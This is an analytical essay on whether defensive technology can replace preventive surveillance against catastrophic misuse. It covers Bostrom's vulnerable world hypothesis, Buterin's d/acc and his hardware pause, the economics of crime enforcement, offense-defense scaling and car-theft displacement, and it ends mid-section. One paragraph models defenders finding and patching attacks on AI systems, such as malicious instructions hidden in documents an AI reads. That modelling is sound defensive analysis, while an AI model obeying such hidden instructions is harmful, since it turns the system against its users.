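# Defensive Technology as a Substitute for Preventive Surveillance

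## Watching people or protecting targets

Preventive surveillance means monitoring people to stop a prohibited act before it happens. In most law enforcement, the police investigate a crime after somebody commits it, and the courts punish the offender. Defensive technology makes an attack fail, reduces the damage or speeds up the repair, whoever the attacker is. Examples include door locks, vaccines, air filters and software patches. Societies have always used both preventive surveillance and defensive technology, and for ordinary crime they don't have to choose between them.

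The choice between watching people and protecting targets becomes pressing when a harm is so large that punishment afterwards is no use. Advances in biology, computing or a field that does not exist yet might one day let a handful of people kill millions. One answer is to watch everyone closely enough to catch the attempt. Another is to make targets so hard to damage that some bans become unnecessary or need only light enforcement. Under light enforcement, an act stays illegal, but the state tolerates some violations and relies on investigation and punishment afterwards. Other proposals combine restrictions on a few especially dangerous capabilities with preparing society for the rest.

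### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for watching people closely is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and humanity has no way to put a ball back once it is drawn.

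Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment, "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret, because other physicists would have discovered it too, and warning colleagues would have spread it. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the physicists it dismissed would speculate about the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and curious people would destroy cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, states survive by using paid informers, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and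 on-the-spot executions for possessing the wrong materials.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction, at the point where the damage would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

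The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world. States cannot reliably intercept individuals or small groups who are preparing something illegal. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary as widely as they do now, so some actors would always be willing to destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these actors the "apocalyptic residual".

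He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each gain a little from an act whose combined effect is ruinous.
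- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the planet): a technology carries a hidden risk and brings disaster by accident.

The debate between surveillance and defense is mostly about Type-1 vulnerabilities, where the danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could release a pathogen that kills billions after a year of work, Bostrom expects civilization would fall within a few years, because one willing group would be enough. He cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as groups that sought such weapons.

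Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred, which in a world of eight billion is over 8,000 people. He therefore thinks deterrence is inadequate even with a perfect arrest rate. Changing minds would also reduce the risk only modestly. Nobody knows whether a future technology would require hundreds of willing people or just one, and Bostrom spreads his uncertainty fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people shifts that number by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). This removes about 10 percent of the risk if the range of uncertainty is three orders wide and 5 percent if it is six, which matches Bostrom's estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

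Bostrom therefore turns to interception, which he illustrates with a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. Suspicious footage goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people supervise the officers. Bostrom says in a footnote that he chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around $140, the whole world could live under the system for less than 1 percent of world GDP. At that price, he thinks the system would plausibly save money through lower crime alone.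 The $140 is a hypothetical figure, not an estimate of what the device would cost, and for eight billion people it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year.

Bostrom stops short of recommending the surveillance in the vignette. He considers secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and greater caution, and finds that none of them works in general. He concludes that only surveillance combined with the power to intercept points toward a general solution. Even that does little about Type-2a, where the dangerous actors are states, so he pairs it with strong global governance. He also supports targeted measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories or having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA for everyone else, but he regards them as partial because they cover special subsets of scenarios and may not last. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance and leaves others to weigh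 the reasons for and against it. In his view, the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance that is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He considers its truth an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Among the dangers, he notes that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that people who feel permanently on the record could become guarded and bland.

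His argument is urgent because a vulnerability could open within days of a careless publication, while a Panopticon would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", a risk that technical safeguards such as "structured transparency" (several independent parties must consent before anyone sees anything) might reduce. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the idea of safeguards further. He doubts that the Panopticon would be worthwhile, but he asks whether somebody could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a regime with very strong guarantees of suppressing catastrophic risks and leaving people at least as free as they are today. He offers no design, but he is hopeful because most existing surveillance systems grew up with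 little outside oversight and without effective competition, so nobody has yet looked hard for better ones.

### When protection closes the gap

Defense has a small but important place in Bostrom's account, where vulnerabilities can close as well as open. The vulnerability in his easy-nukes story closes when people can affordably stop nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage, or when they lose the ability to set them off. But protection may not be possible, as he suspects for nuclear weapons, and then the world stays vulnerable permanently.

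A technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely given whatever vaccines, filters and walls the world has. Someone who replies that good vaccines would handle an engineered plague is therefore denying that the plague would be a black ball. They are not disputing what Bostrom thinks people would have to do if it were one. So the disagreement is mostly empirical, about how often protection will be possible and whether it will come in time.

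In his notes, Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple and immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. He contrasts Bostrom's view with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to arrive even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He first assumed that the laws of physics and the current level of technology determine whether this hypothesis is true, but came to think this too simple because danger also depends on the surroundings. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on what existing immune systems can do against it, and fire is much easier to live with where there are fire-retardant materials, firefighters and fire laws. If he is right, a society can to some extent make itself less vulnerable by building defenses.

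Bostrom uses the term differential technological development for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first or at least not long after. The principle makes sense even if every possible invention will eventually be made, because the order still matters. He would discourage research into laser isotope separation, which could make uranium enrichment easier, and promote outbreak monitoring and air filtration. He does not think this is enough by itself, because for some dangers protection may be much harder to develop than destruction, and attackers may keep the advantage even when technology has advanced about as far as it can. The outcome then depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to prevent it.

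### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain network Ethereum, has much the same preference for protective technology but reaches a conclusion far from the Panopticon. In November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). A little over a year later, Buterin (2025) restated the program in *d/acc*, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He explains it by considering what happens if each part is dropped. Without acceleration, people try to slow technology down, which he considers harmful and unstable, since whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some areas, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but doesn't think it can work forever. Without the preference for defense, the world remains vulnerable to catastrophe, or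 to someone who takes power by posing as its protector and never gives it up. Without decentralization and democracy, safety comes through central control.

The freedom tag is his example of that last mistake, and he quotes Bostrom's description of it. He attributes the idea to people who fear that extreme central control is the only solution, which is a stronger claim than any Bostrom makes. He objects that the central authority is often the source of the risk. His evidence comes from Covid: government-funded research may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus is airborne, and coercive distancing and vaccine mandates set off a political backlash. The pandemic's origin remains in dispute, as he acknowledges with "may". The other two examples concern errors and overreach in a crisis, and they suggest that a single authority able to watch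 everyone could be confidently wrong.

Buterin also argues that decentralized, democratic and liberal institutions do best where defense is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. His models are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia whose peoples long lived largely beyond the reach of states, and he contrasts them with the lords and castles of feudal Europe. But castles were excellent defensive technology. Easy defense favors liberty only when ordinary people hold the defenses, which is presumably why he specifies "decentralized" as well as "defensive". The mechanism is plausible, though two favorable examples do not establish a historical law. He has since continued the theme in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), which discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that provide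 safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that defenses might be enough if strong AI were fifty years away. But if artificial general intelligence is three years away and superintelligence another three after that, nobody will have time to build them, and governments must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin's first essay called for no specific way to do this, but his second names two. He would begin with legal liability for harm, which also gives people a reason to pay for defenses. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would accept a "soft pause" on hardware.

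The soft pause is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. One way to do this is to put a trusted chip in every industrial-scale AI machine, so that the machine runs only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Because the signatures would not be tied to particular devices, the three bodies could not license one machine without licensing all of them, and no government could quietly exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover consumer laptops.

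This is a large concession for somebody who distrusts centralized power. All three signatures are necessary, so any one of the bodies could stop every large AI machine on Earth by withholding its own. But the bodies could not watch anybody. The control applies to a small class of industrial equipment, and random inspection could verify it. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps with holes in them because, he says, a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He sees the pause as a way to buy time for defenses.

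### Adaptation, and four things called defense

A third position combines restriction and defense from the start. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide responses to dangerous AI into those that change which capabilities exist and who gets them, and those that reduce the harm once a capability has spread, which they call adaptation. They argue that restrictions become less effective over time, partly because training costs fall. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. To keep controlling every capable developer, a government would have to oversee ever smaller actors, perhaps one day individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable, but they still want adaptation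 to complement restrictions rather than replace them.

Bernardi and colleagues' framework divides an attack into use, initial harm and final impact, and looks for ways to intervene before each. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. The company can *avoid* some such attacks by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the state can help by credibly threatening punishment. The company can *defend* itself by training staff to recognize the emails and by letting very few people open sensitive files. It can prepare to *remedy* a successful theft by planting misleading documents among the real ones, so that the buyer learns less. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to help people think of options, and do not claim to have shown that any particular measure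 works. Several of the options also involve monitoring, such as better detection of intruders in critical computer systems, or proof of humanity for anyone who opens a social media account.

People use "defense" to mean quite different things, four of which can be distinguished by what each does to an attack and how much surveillance it still requires.

*Blocking access* keeps materials, tools or information away from a would-be attacker. Bostrom's closely monitored DNA suppliers are an example. This is the closest of the four to surveillance, since somebody has to check who wants access and why. It also fails when the ingredients are everywhere, as the glass and batteries were in the easy-nukes story.

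*Resisting attack* means that an attacker tries and fails, as when staff spot a deceptive email or the owner of a program has already fixed the flaw being targeted. The defender need not know who the attacker is, or that there was one, but the protection has to be in place wherever an attacker might strike.

*Limiting spread* means keeping an attack from growing if it succeeds somewhere. Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042, using invented numbers. Air filtering has already cut transmission heavily, and pocket testers detect the new virus in the air. About 60 percent of people wear a mask if their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. That pushes the average number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak dies away within two months. His alternative still involves monitoring. Authorities and volunteers test wastewater and analyze social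 media, and thousands of devices share air data under cryptographic protection. But the monitoring is aimed mainly at the virus, and nobody in the story has to identify the person who released it, if anybody did.

*Recovering* reduces how long damage lasts. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting an electrical grid, and compensation schemes that spread the cost. Recovery does little against a pathogen that kills billions, because the deaths are permanent. It matters more for the economic half of Bostrom's threshold, where a collapse in world output counts as devastation only if it lasts longer than ten years.

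## How limiting the damage changes the enforcement a ban needs

A ban can be worth having even if some people break it. The standard economic explanation comes from Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offense when the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. The state can change that comparison through the chance of punishment, *p*, and the size of the penalty, *f*. For somebody who judges gambles by their average result, crime pays when

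gain > *p* × *f*

George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which deters roughly as much as a certain loss of $100. That penalty would not deter a fraud worth $300. To deter it, the state would have to convict more than 30 percent of such offenders or raise the fine above $3,000.

Convicting more people takes more police and courts. Becker cites estimates that US police and courts in 1965 spent an average of about $500 on each reported major felony and about $2,000 on each person arrested. He looks for the policy that minimizes the sum of the net harm of offenses, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. That policy usually leaves some crime, which is why Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, writes of an optimal amount of crime. If another $2,000 of police work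 would prevent only $1,500 of harm, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

Stigler points out that raising the penalty, which looks cheaper, soon stops working. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. He also warns against enforcing too much. The police could easily catch most of the guilty if nobody minded how many innocent people they convicted, but those convictions are harmful in themselves and make it less worthwhile to obey the law.

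Stigler expects societies to come close to complete enforcement only for "crimes of enormous importance". The catastrophes that worry Bostrom are the extreme case. Almost any spending to prevent them looks justified, and because no penalty deters the people he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the only option is to stop them before they act.

But the state and the offender aren't the only people who affect the outcome. Stigler notes that Fort Knox is harder to enter than a liquor store, and that a government can raise a counterfeiter's costs by making genuine money more complicated. If an attempt succeeds only with probability *s*, then crime pays when

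*s* × gain > *p* × *f*

A $300 fraud that works one time in four is worth $75 on average, which is less than the $100 expected fine, so the fraudster gives up without any new policing. Protection can therefore help deter offenders who want money. Against offenders who want destruction, it helps mainly by making attacks fail or do less damage.

### The share of attempts that must be stopped

Suppose a government knows roughly how often people will attempt some terrible act. Then

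expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If the police intercept a share *x* of the attempts before they can do any harm, the harm that remains is (1 − *x*) × expected harm. Setting this equal to the harm that the society will tolerate gives

share to intercept = 1 − tolerated harm ÷ expected harm

When expected harm is already below the tolerated level, the share is zero.

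In this invented example, people make ten attempts a decade to release a pathogen, half succeed, and each success kills 10 million people. The society will tolerate an average of 50,000 deaths a decade from this cause. The last row of the table assumes that the government relaxes the ban and attempts rise fivefold as a result.

| Situation | Attempts per decade | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per decade | Share to intercept |
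|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 10 | 10 million | 50 million | 99.9% |
| Damage cut 100-fold | 10 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 90% |
| Damage cut 1,000-fold | 10 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0% |
| Damage cut 1,000-fold, ban relaxed | 50 | 10,000 | 250,000 | 80% |

With no defense, the police must miss no more than one attempt in a thousand. At ten attempts a decade, that is one miss every thousand years. No police force can meet that limit by following up tips, because some plotters tell nobody and buy nothing unusual, so there is pressure to watch everyone.

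Watching everyone produces false alarms. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains ten plotters, and its monitoring flags 99.9 percent of plotters and 0.1 percent of everybody else. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people along with the ten plotters. Bostrom thinks that after a few major cities were destroyed, the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In this example, the monitoring would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter.

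If the police must stop 90 percent of attempts, they can miss one a decade. That is still a demanding standard, and nobody knows what share of such plots ordinary investigation would catch. Defenses can look useless for a long time because the first hundredfold cut in damage lowers the required share by less than ten percentage points. The next tenfold cut lowers it from 90 percent to zero.

The last two rows are the difference between light enforcement and no ban at all. When the government needs to intercept nobody, it can stop monitoring people in advance, but the law and the threat of punishment may still be what keeps attempts at ten. If they rise to fifty, the government has to go back to intercepting 80 percent, or cut the damage a further fivefold, to 2,000 deaths per success. The general condition for doing without interception is

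damage per success ≤ tolerated harm ÷ (attempts × chance of success)

The damage cap is the upper limit on the harm that one successful attack can do. How much attempts would rise without a ban depends on whom the ban was deterring. If it mostly deterred curious or greedy people, the rise could be large. These newcomers may also be less skilled than the people who were willing to break the law. If so, the average attempt would be less likely to succeed, and the fivefold figure would overstate the danger.

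The formula uses averages, but two policies with the same average death toll can lead to attacks of very different size and frequency. With 99.9 percent interception and no defense, one attack succeeds about every 2,000 years and kills 10 million people. With a thousandfold cut in deaths per attack and no interception, one succeeds every two years and kills 10,000, more than three times the death toll of September 11, 2001. A public that accepted 50,000 deaths a decade in principle might demand mass surveillance after the second or third such attack. The tolerated harm is therefore a political judgment that has to cover the size and frequency of attacks as well as the average death toll.

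### Whether defense gets easier as both sides spend more

The formula treats the chance of success and the damage as fixed numbers, but both depend on what attackers and defenders spend. The usual term for this relationship is the offense-defense balance, which Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define for war as a ratio of the two sides' costs. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) finds that writers on computer security also use the term for spending, damage, the power to coerce and even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition is possible or desirable.

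Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio can also change as both sides grow. A wall along half of a border is nearly worthless because the attacker can go around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern frontier, and in 1940 Germany invaded where the line did not reach. Cost seems to have been a significant reason the line stopped short, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both countries had spent double.

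Their simplest model concerns "zero days", flaws in software that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*, each searching at random. The expected number of zero days is then

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding them. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days (flaws the defender has not found), because the two have probably found different flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. The number falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

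They find the same pattern in a model of an invasion. Suppose a front has ten points, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at any of them, and each side can fit at most one unit of troops at a point. With two units on each side, the defender spreads its troops across all ten points, the attacker concentrates on two, and 1.2 units get through. With five units on each side, the defender has half a unit at every point. The attacker can bring at most one unit to any point, so nobody gets through.

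The pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold. Full protection of a point must stop attacks at that point. The defender must be able to afford full protection everywhere. At some lower level of spending, the attacker must be much stronger at one or more points. And the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, but do real harm if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defense probably breaks the second condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 80 percent of the time, 4 percent of the missiles get through, which averages 0.4 out of ten or four out of a hundred. Doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the hits on the ship at any scale, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors without them colliding. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that swarms of defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate,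 might one day form such a wall, but they are far from certain.

The argument gives only limited hope for defense, because it describes a single round of conflict in which nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the long run favors defenders of software only if they find large majorities of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. They also leave to future work attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism, where the choice between defense and surveillance matters most. For a pathogen, the points to protect are people, and a new pathogen may make everyone's earlier protection useless at once, which looks more like a growing list of flaws than a fixed one.

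Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out what happens on a growing list. They study AI systems, where an attack might be a malicious instruction hidden in a document that the system reads. On a fixed, finite list of possible attacks, defenders will eventually cover everything if they meet three requirements: testers always have some minimum chance of finding each open attack, the defenders repair whatever the testers find, and later updates never undo a repair. The chance that anything is still open after *t* rounds is at most

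*N* × (1 − ε)^*t*

where *N* is the number of attacks and ε is the minimum chance of finding each one in a round. With 1,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance, defenders can be 99 percent sure of having covered them all after about 1,150 rounds.

If the list of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because the system learns to handle longer conversations, defenders can still block each attack eventually. But at any given moment some attack may still work, and a persistent attacker needs only one. Majumdar and Chavan therefore study how much a defender should spend to make searching for attacks unprofitable, and how to divide the money between finding flaws early and repairing them fast. In their numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten a break-in without making one less likely. In the interception formula, this means less damage per successful attack but the same chance of success.

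Partial gains for defense don't always make people safer, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense has a strong advantage. They do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because they must then arm heavily to deter attack, and the wars that still happen are large. So if offense starts with a strong advantage, a modest improvement in defense could leave both states worse off. This result depends on rivals arming against each other. If a lone attacker will strike anyway, reducing the damage per attack makes people safer.

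### Layers that fail together

Defenders rarely rely on one barrier. Suppose a building has air filters, staff who wear masks and a stock of medicine, and that each of these fails 10 percent of the time against a given attack. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. In the invented pathogen example, three such layers would cut the 50 million expected deaths a thousandfold, and the government would no longer need to intercept anyone.

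Now add a 2 percent chance that something defeats all three layers at once. Perhaps the same company supplies the filters and the masks, and its tests were wrong. Perhaps the designers of every layer made the same mistaken assumption about the pathogen, or an insider holds all the keys. The probability of total failure becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percent, which is 21 times higher. Expected deaths are then about 1.05 million a decade, and the government must intercept about 95 percent of attempts. A 2 percent chance of a shared failure is enough to bring back most of the policing that the three layers were supposed to replace.

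A fourth layer with the same 10 percent failure rate would reduce the total failure rate only from 2.10 to 2.01 percent, while halving the shared risk would reduce it to 1.1 percent. Money is therefore better spent on making the layers differ, for example in their suppliers, power sources and physical principles, even if each layer becomes a little less reliable.

Lohn's review of arguments about computer security contains two claims that look contradictory. One is that attackers must penetrate all defenses, which favors the defender. The other is that attackers need only one success, which favors the attacker. Both can be true, because the first is about the layers around one target and the second is about a large number of targets. If three independent layers protect each of 1,000 offices, and an attacker tries them all, the chance that at least one office falls is

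1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Whether this matters depends on what an attacker can reach by breaching one office. If the attacker gets only that office's files, the damage cap holds. If one office gives access to the other 999, the attacker will probably get everything, despite the 0.1 percent failure rate at each office. Lohn's list of the characteristics of cyber conflict includes common-mode failures on the internet, where the same flaw brings down many systems at once. Such a flaw can both defeat the layers of defense and connect the targets.

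### Temporary bans and the defenders' head start

Because vulnerabilities can close, a ban might be necessary only temporarily. Suppose that in the pathogen example better defenses cut the damage tenfold every five years. The share of attempts that the government must intercept would fall from 99.9 percent at the start to 99 percent after five years, 90 percent after ten and zero after fifteen. The government could enforce the ban harshly at first and more lightly as defenses improved.

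The period when a ban needs the strictest enforcement may also be the easiest to police. Bostrom observes that a dangerous technology may at first be so difficult to use that, for several years, only specialists in a particular type of laboratory could misuse it. Carefully screening the people who work there could then reduce the risk noticeably without monitoring the whole population, and other protections could follow before the technique spread. Screening doesn't work for discoveries like his "easy nukes", which anyone can use from the first day.

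*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes a similar argument about AI. The progress that makes training cheaper for small developers also lets the biggest developers do more with their money, and they usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They could use that lead to build defenses, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

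This head start is enough only if defenders can build the defense and install it everywhere before it ends. If a dangerous capability spreads two years after the leaders discover it, and the repair takes six months, defenders need no ban. If the defense is a network of vaccine factories that takes five years to build, a restriction would have to cover the remaining three years. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader who publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, ends the head start immediately and permanently. They also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favor attackers so greatly that even a superior model would not provide an adequate defense, and they want governments to prepare restrictions for those fields early.

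Until a good defense is in place, a restriction may be justified under three conditions that Anderljung and Hazell (2023) propose in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*: other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. They add the third condition because a blunt restriction can prevent more good uses than bad ones. Although they are writing about AI, the conditions fit any temporary ban. They also imply that a ban should end once a good defense is in place, because other measures are then enough and the harm is no longer high.

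A ban may continue even if defenses would be enough without it. Stigler complains that an enforcement agency's annual report is in effect a justification of its past spending and a plea for more. His example is the US Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 could report inspecting 12,625 plants for truthful labels on furs and textiles and settling 213 cases. He thinks agencies neither offer nor have a criterion for how much enforcement is right. An agency enforcing a ban on a catastrophic technology could justify its spending even more easily. If no attack comes, its officials can claim the credit, and nobody can easily prove that the defenses would have been enough. Bostrom himself quotes a warning that a surveillance system, once established, "would be difficult to dismantle".

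Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a crueler one built in a panic. This is a fair point where somebody would otherwise build the system badly, but it is weaker where a narrower restriction, such as a control on one kind of equipment, would have been enough. Such controls leave less to abuse, since a licensing office for laboratory machines cannot easily start reading everyone's messages.

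A legislature could also make the law expire. Buterin's proposed hardware pause, for example, would last a year or two. A fixed date makes officials argue for renewal, but the law may expire before the defense is ready. The legislature can avoid that problem by having the law end when a measurable condition is met, such as enough vaccine capacity to supply everyone within a set number of weeks. Somebody then has to judge whether the condition has been met, and it should not be the agency that would lose its budget when the law ends.

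### Doubts about an untested cap

All of this assumes that the government knows what its defenses can do. A critic could object that nobody knows how much damage the defenses will let through until a real attacker has tried to beat them, and that by then it is too late.

Someone who calculates how much damage an attacker could do can make the same kind of mistake as the scientists behind Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb test the United States carried out in 1954. They calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, by assuming that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed too, and the yield was 15 megatons. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had allowed for error in their numbers, but not in their understanding of the reaction.

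Even a small doubt about the cap greatly increases the share of attempts the government must intercept. Suppose there are still ten attempts a decade, and the designers claim that an attack can now kill only 10,000 people, but there is some chance that the defenses are worthless and an attack would still kill 10 million. If that chance is 10 percent, the government must intercept 99 percent of attempts, almost as many as before. With a 1 percent chance it must intercept 91 percent, and with a 0.1 percent chance, 50 percent. To do without interception altogether, the government would need to be practically certain that the defenses work, or to have a cap well below 10,000.

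The objection is therefore a strong one against abolishing enforcement on the basis of a calculation. But surveillance is no easier to verify. To be 95 percent confident that the police miss fewer than one attempt in a thousand, a government would need to see them catch about 3,000 in a row. At ten attempts a decade, that would take 3,000 years, and the government would still have to know about every attempt.

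Defenders can test many defenses quickly by attacking them themselves. A company can hire people to break into its own network every week, and engineers can measure an air filter against harmless particles. Some limits on damage hardly depend on how well a defense performs. If a factory splits a store of toxic gas equally among twenty sites far apart, one explosion cannot release more than a twentieth of it. Limits on the damage from engineered pathogens are the hardest to test, because nobody may release one to see what happens. The evidence has to come from natural outbreaks, which may not behave like a pathogen designed to get past the defenses.

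Small real attacks also provide some evidence, but a patient attacker may save the best method until it will do the most harm. Lohn lists the freedom to choose when to strike as one of the attacker's advantages. A run of minor attacks that the defenses contained is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Given these doubts, it is reasonable to keep some enforcement while testing continues, and each kind of protection can reduce the harm when the other fails. In the example, a cap with a 1 percent chance of being worthless, combined with police who catch nine attempts in ten, leaves about 55,000 expected deaths a decade, close to what the society will tolerate. Neither would be nearly enough alone. The police would still have to catch most plotters, but they could miss one attempt a decade instead of one every thousand years. This works only if the same mistake does not defeat both protections.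 If the police look only for the pathogens that the vaccines were designed to stop, an attacker who chooses a different one will get past both.

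## Car theft and target hardening

Ordinary crime provides evidence about defensive technology that catastrophes can't. Thieves target cars every day, insurers and governments record the losses, and researchers can compare cars that have a defense with cars that don't.

Criminology also has a tradition of protecting things instead of policing people. Ronald Clarke, a psychologist who worked for the British Home Office and later at Rutgers University, developed this approach, called situational crime prevention, from the 1970s onward. While most theories of crime try to explain why certain people become offenders, Clarke asked what makes a particular offense easy, safe and rewarding in a particular place, and how to change that. For example, a bus company can stop carrying cash, and a carmaker can fit a better lock, a technique called target hardening. Clarke and Derek Cornish eventually listed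 25 such techniques. Some involve watching, with cameras or guards for example, but a guard in a parking garage watches a place and doesn't need to know who anyone is.

### Whether crime just moves elsewhere

The standard objection to target hardening is that a better lock on one car sends the thief to the next. Criminologists call this displacement, and Guerette's guide for American police, *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (2009), lists five kinds. A thief who can't take a protected car might come back at another hour (temporal displacement), try another neighborhood (spatial), choose an older car (target), steal the key (tactical) or burgle houses instead (offense).

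Displacement can still leave people better off. If a project prevents 100 crimes and causes 50 elsewhere, there are 50 fewer. But displacement can also do harm, as when a thief who can't start a parked car threatens a driver with a knife instead. Crime sometimes also falls against targets that nobody protected, which is called diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know exactly which cars or streets have the new protection, so they avoid the whole area.

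To measure either effect, researchers count crimes before and after the change in the protected area, in an adjacent buffer area where displaced crime would probably go, and in a control area far enough away to be unaffected. Guerette's slides *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion* describe this design. Suppose crimes fall from 200 to 90 in the protected area, rise from 100 to 108 in the buffer, and fall from 1,000 to 900 in the control area. Had the first two areas followed the control area's 10 percent decline, the protected area would have had 180 crimes and the buffer 90. The project therefore prevented 90 crimes in the protected area and displaced 18 to the buffer, or 20 percent of the number prevented. Researchers report this as a weighted displacement quotient of −0.2. A quotient below −1 would mean that the project displaced more crime than it prevented.

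Guerette and the criminologist Kate Bowers looked for such effects in more than 200 evaluations of situational prevention. Of these, 102 had checked for displacement or diffusion in some way, often several times each. Guerette's guide gives the results of 572 checks:

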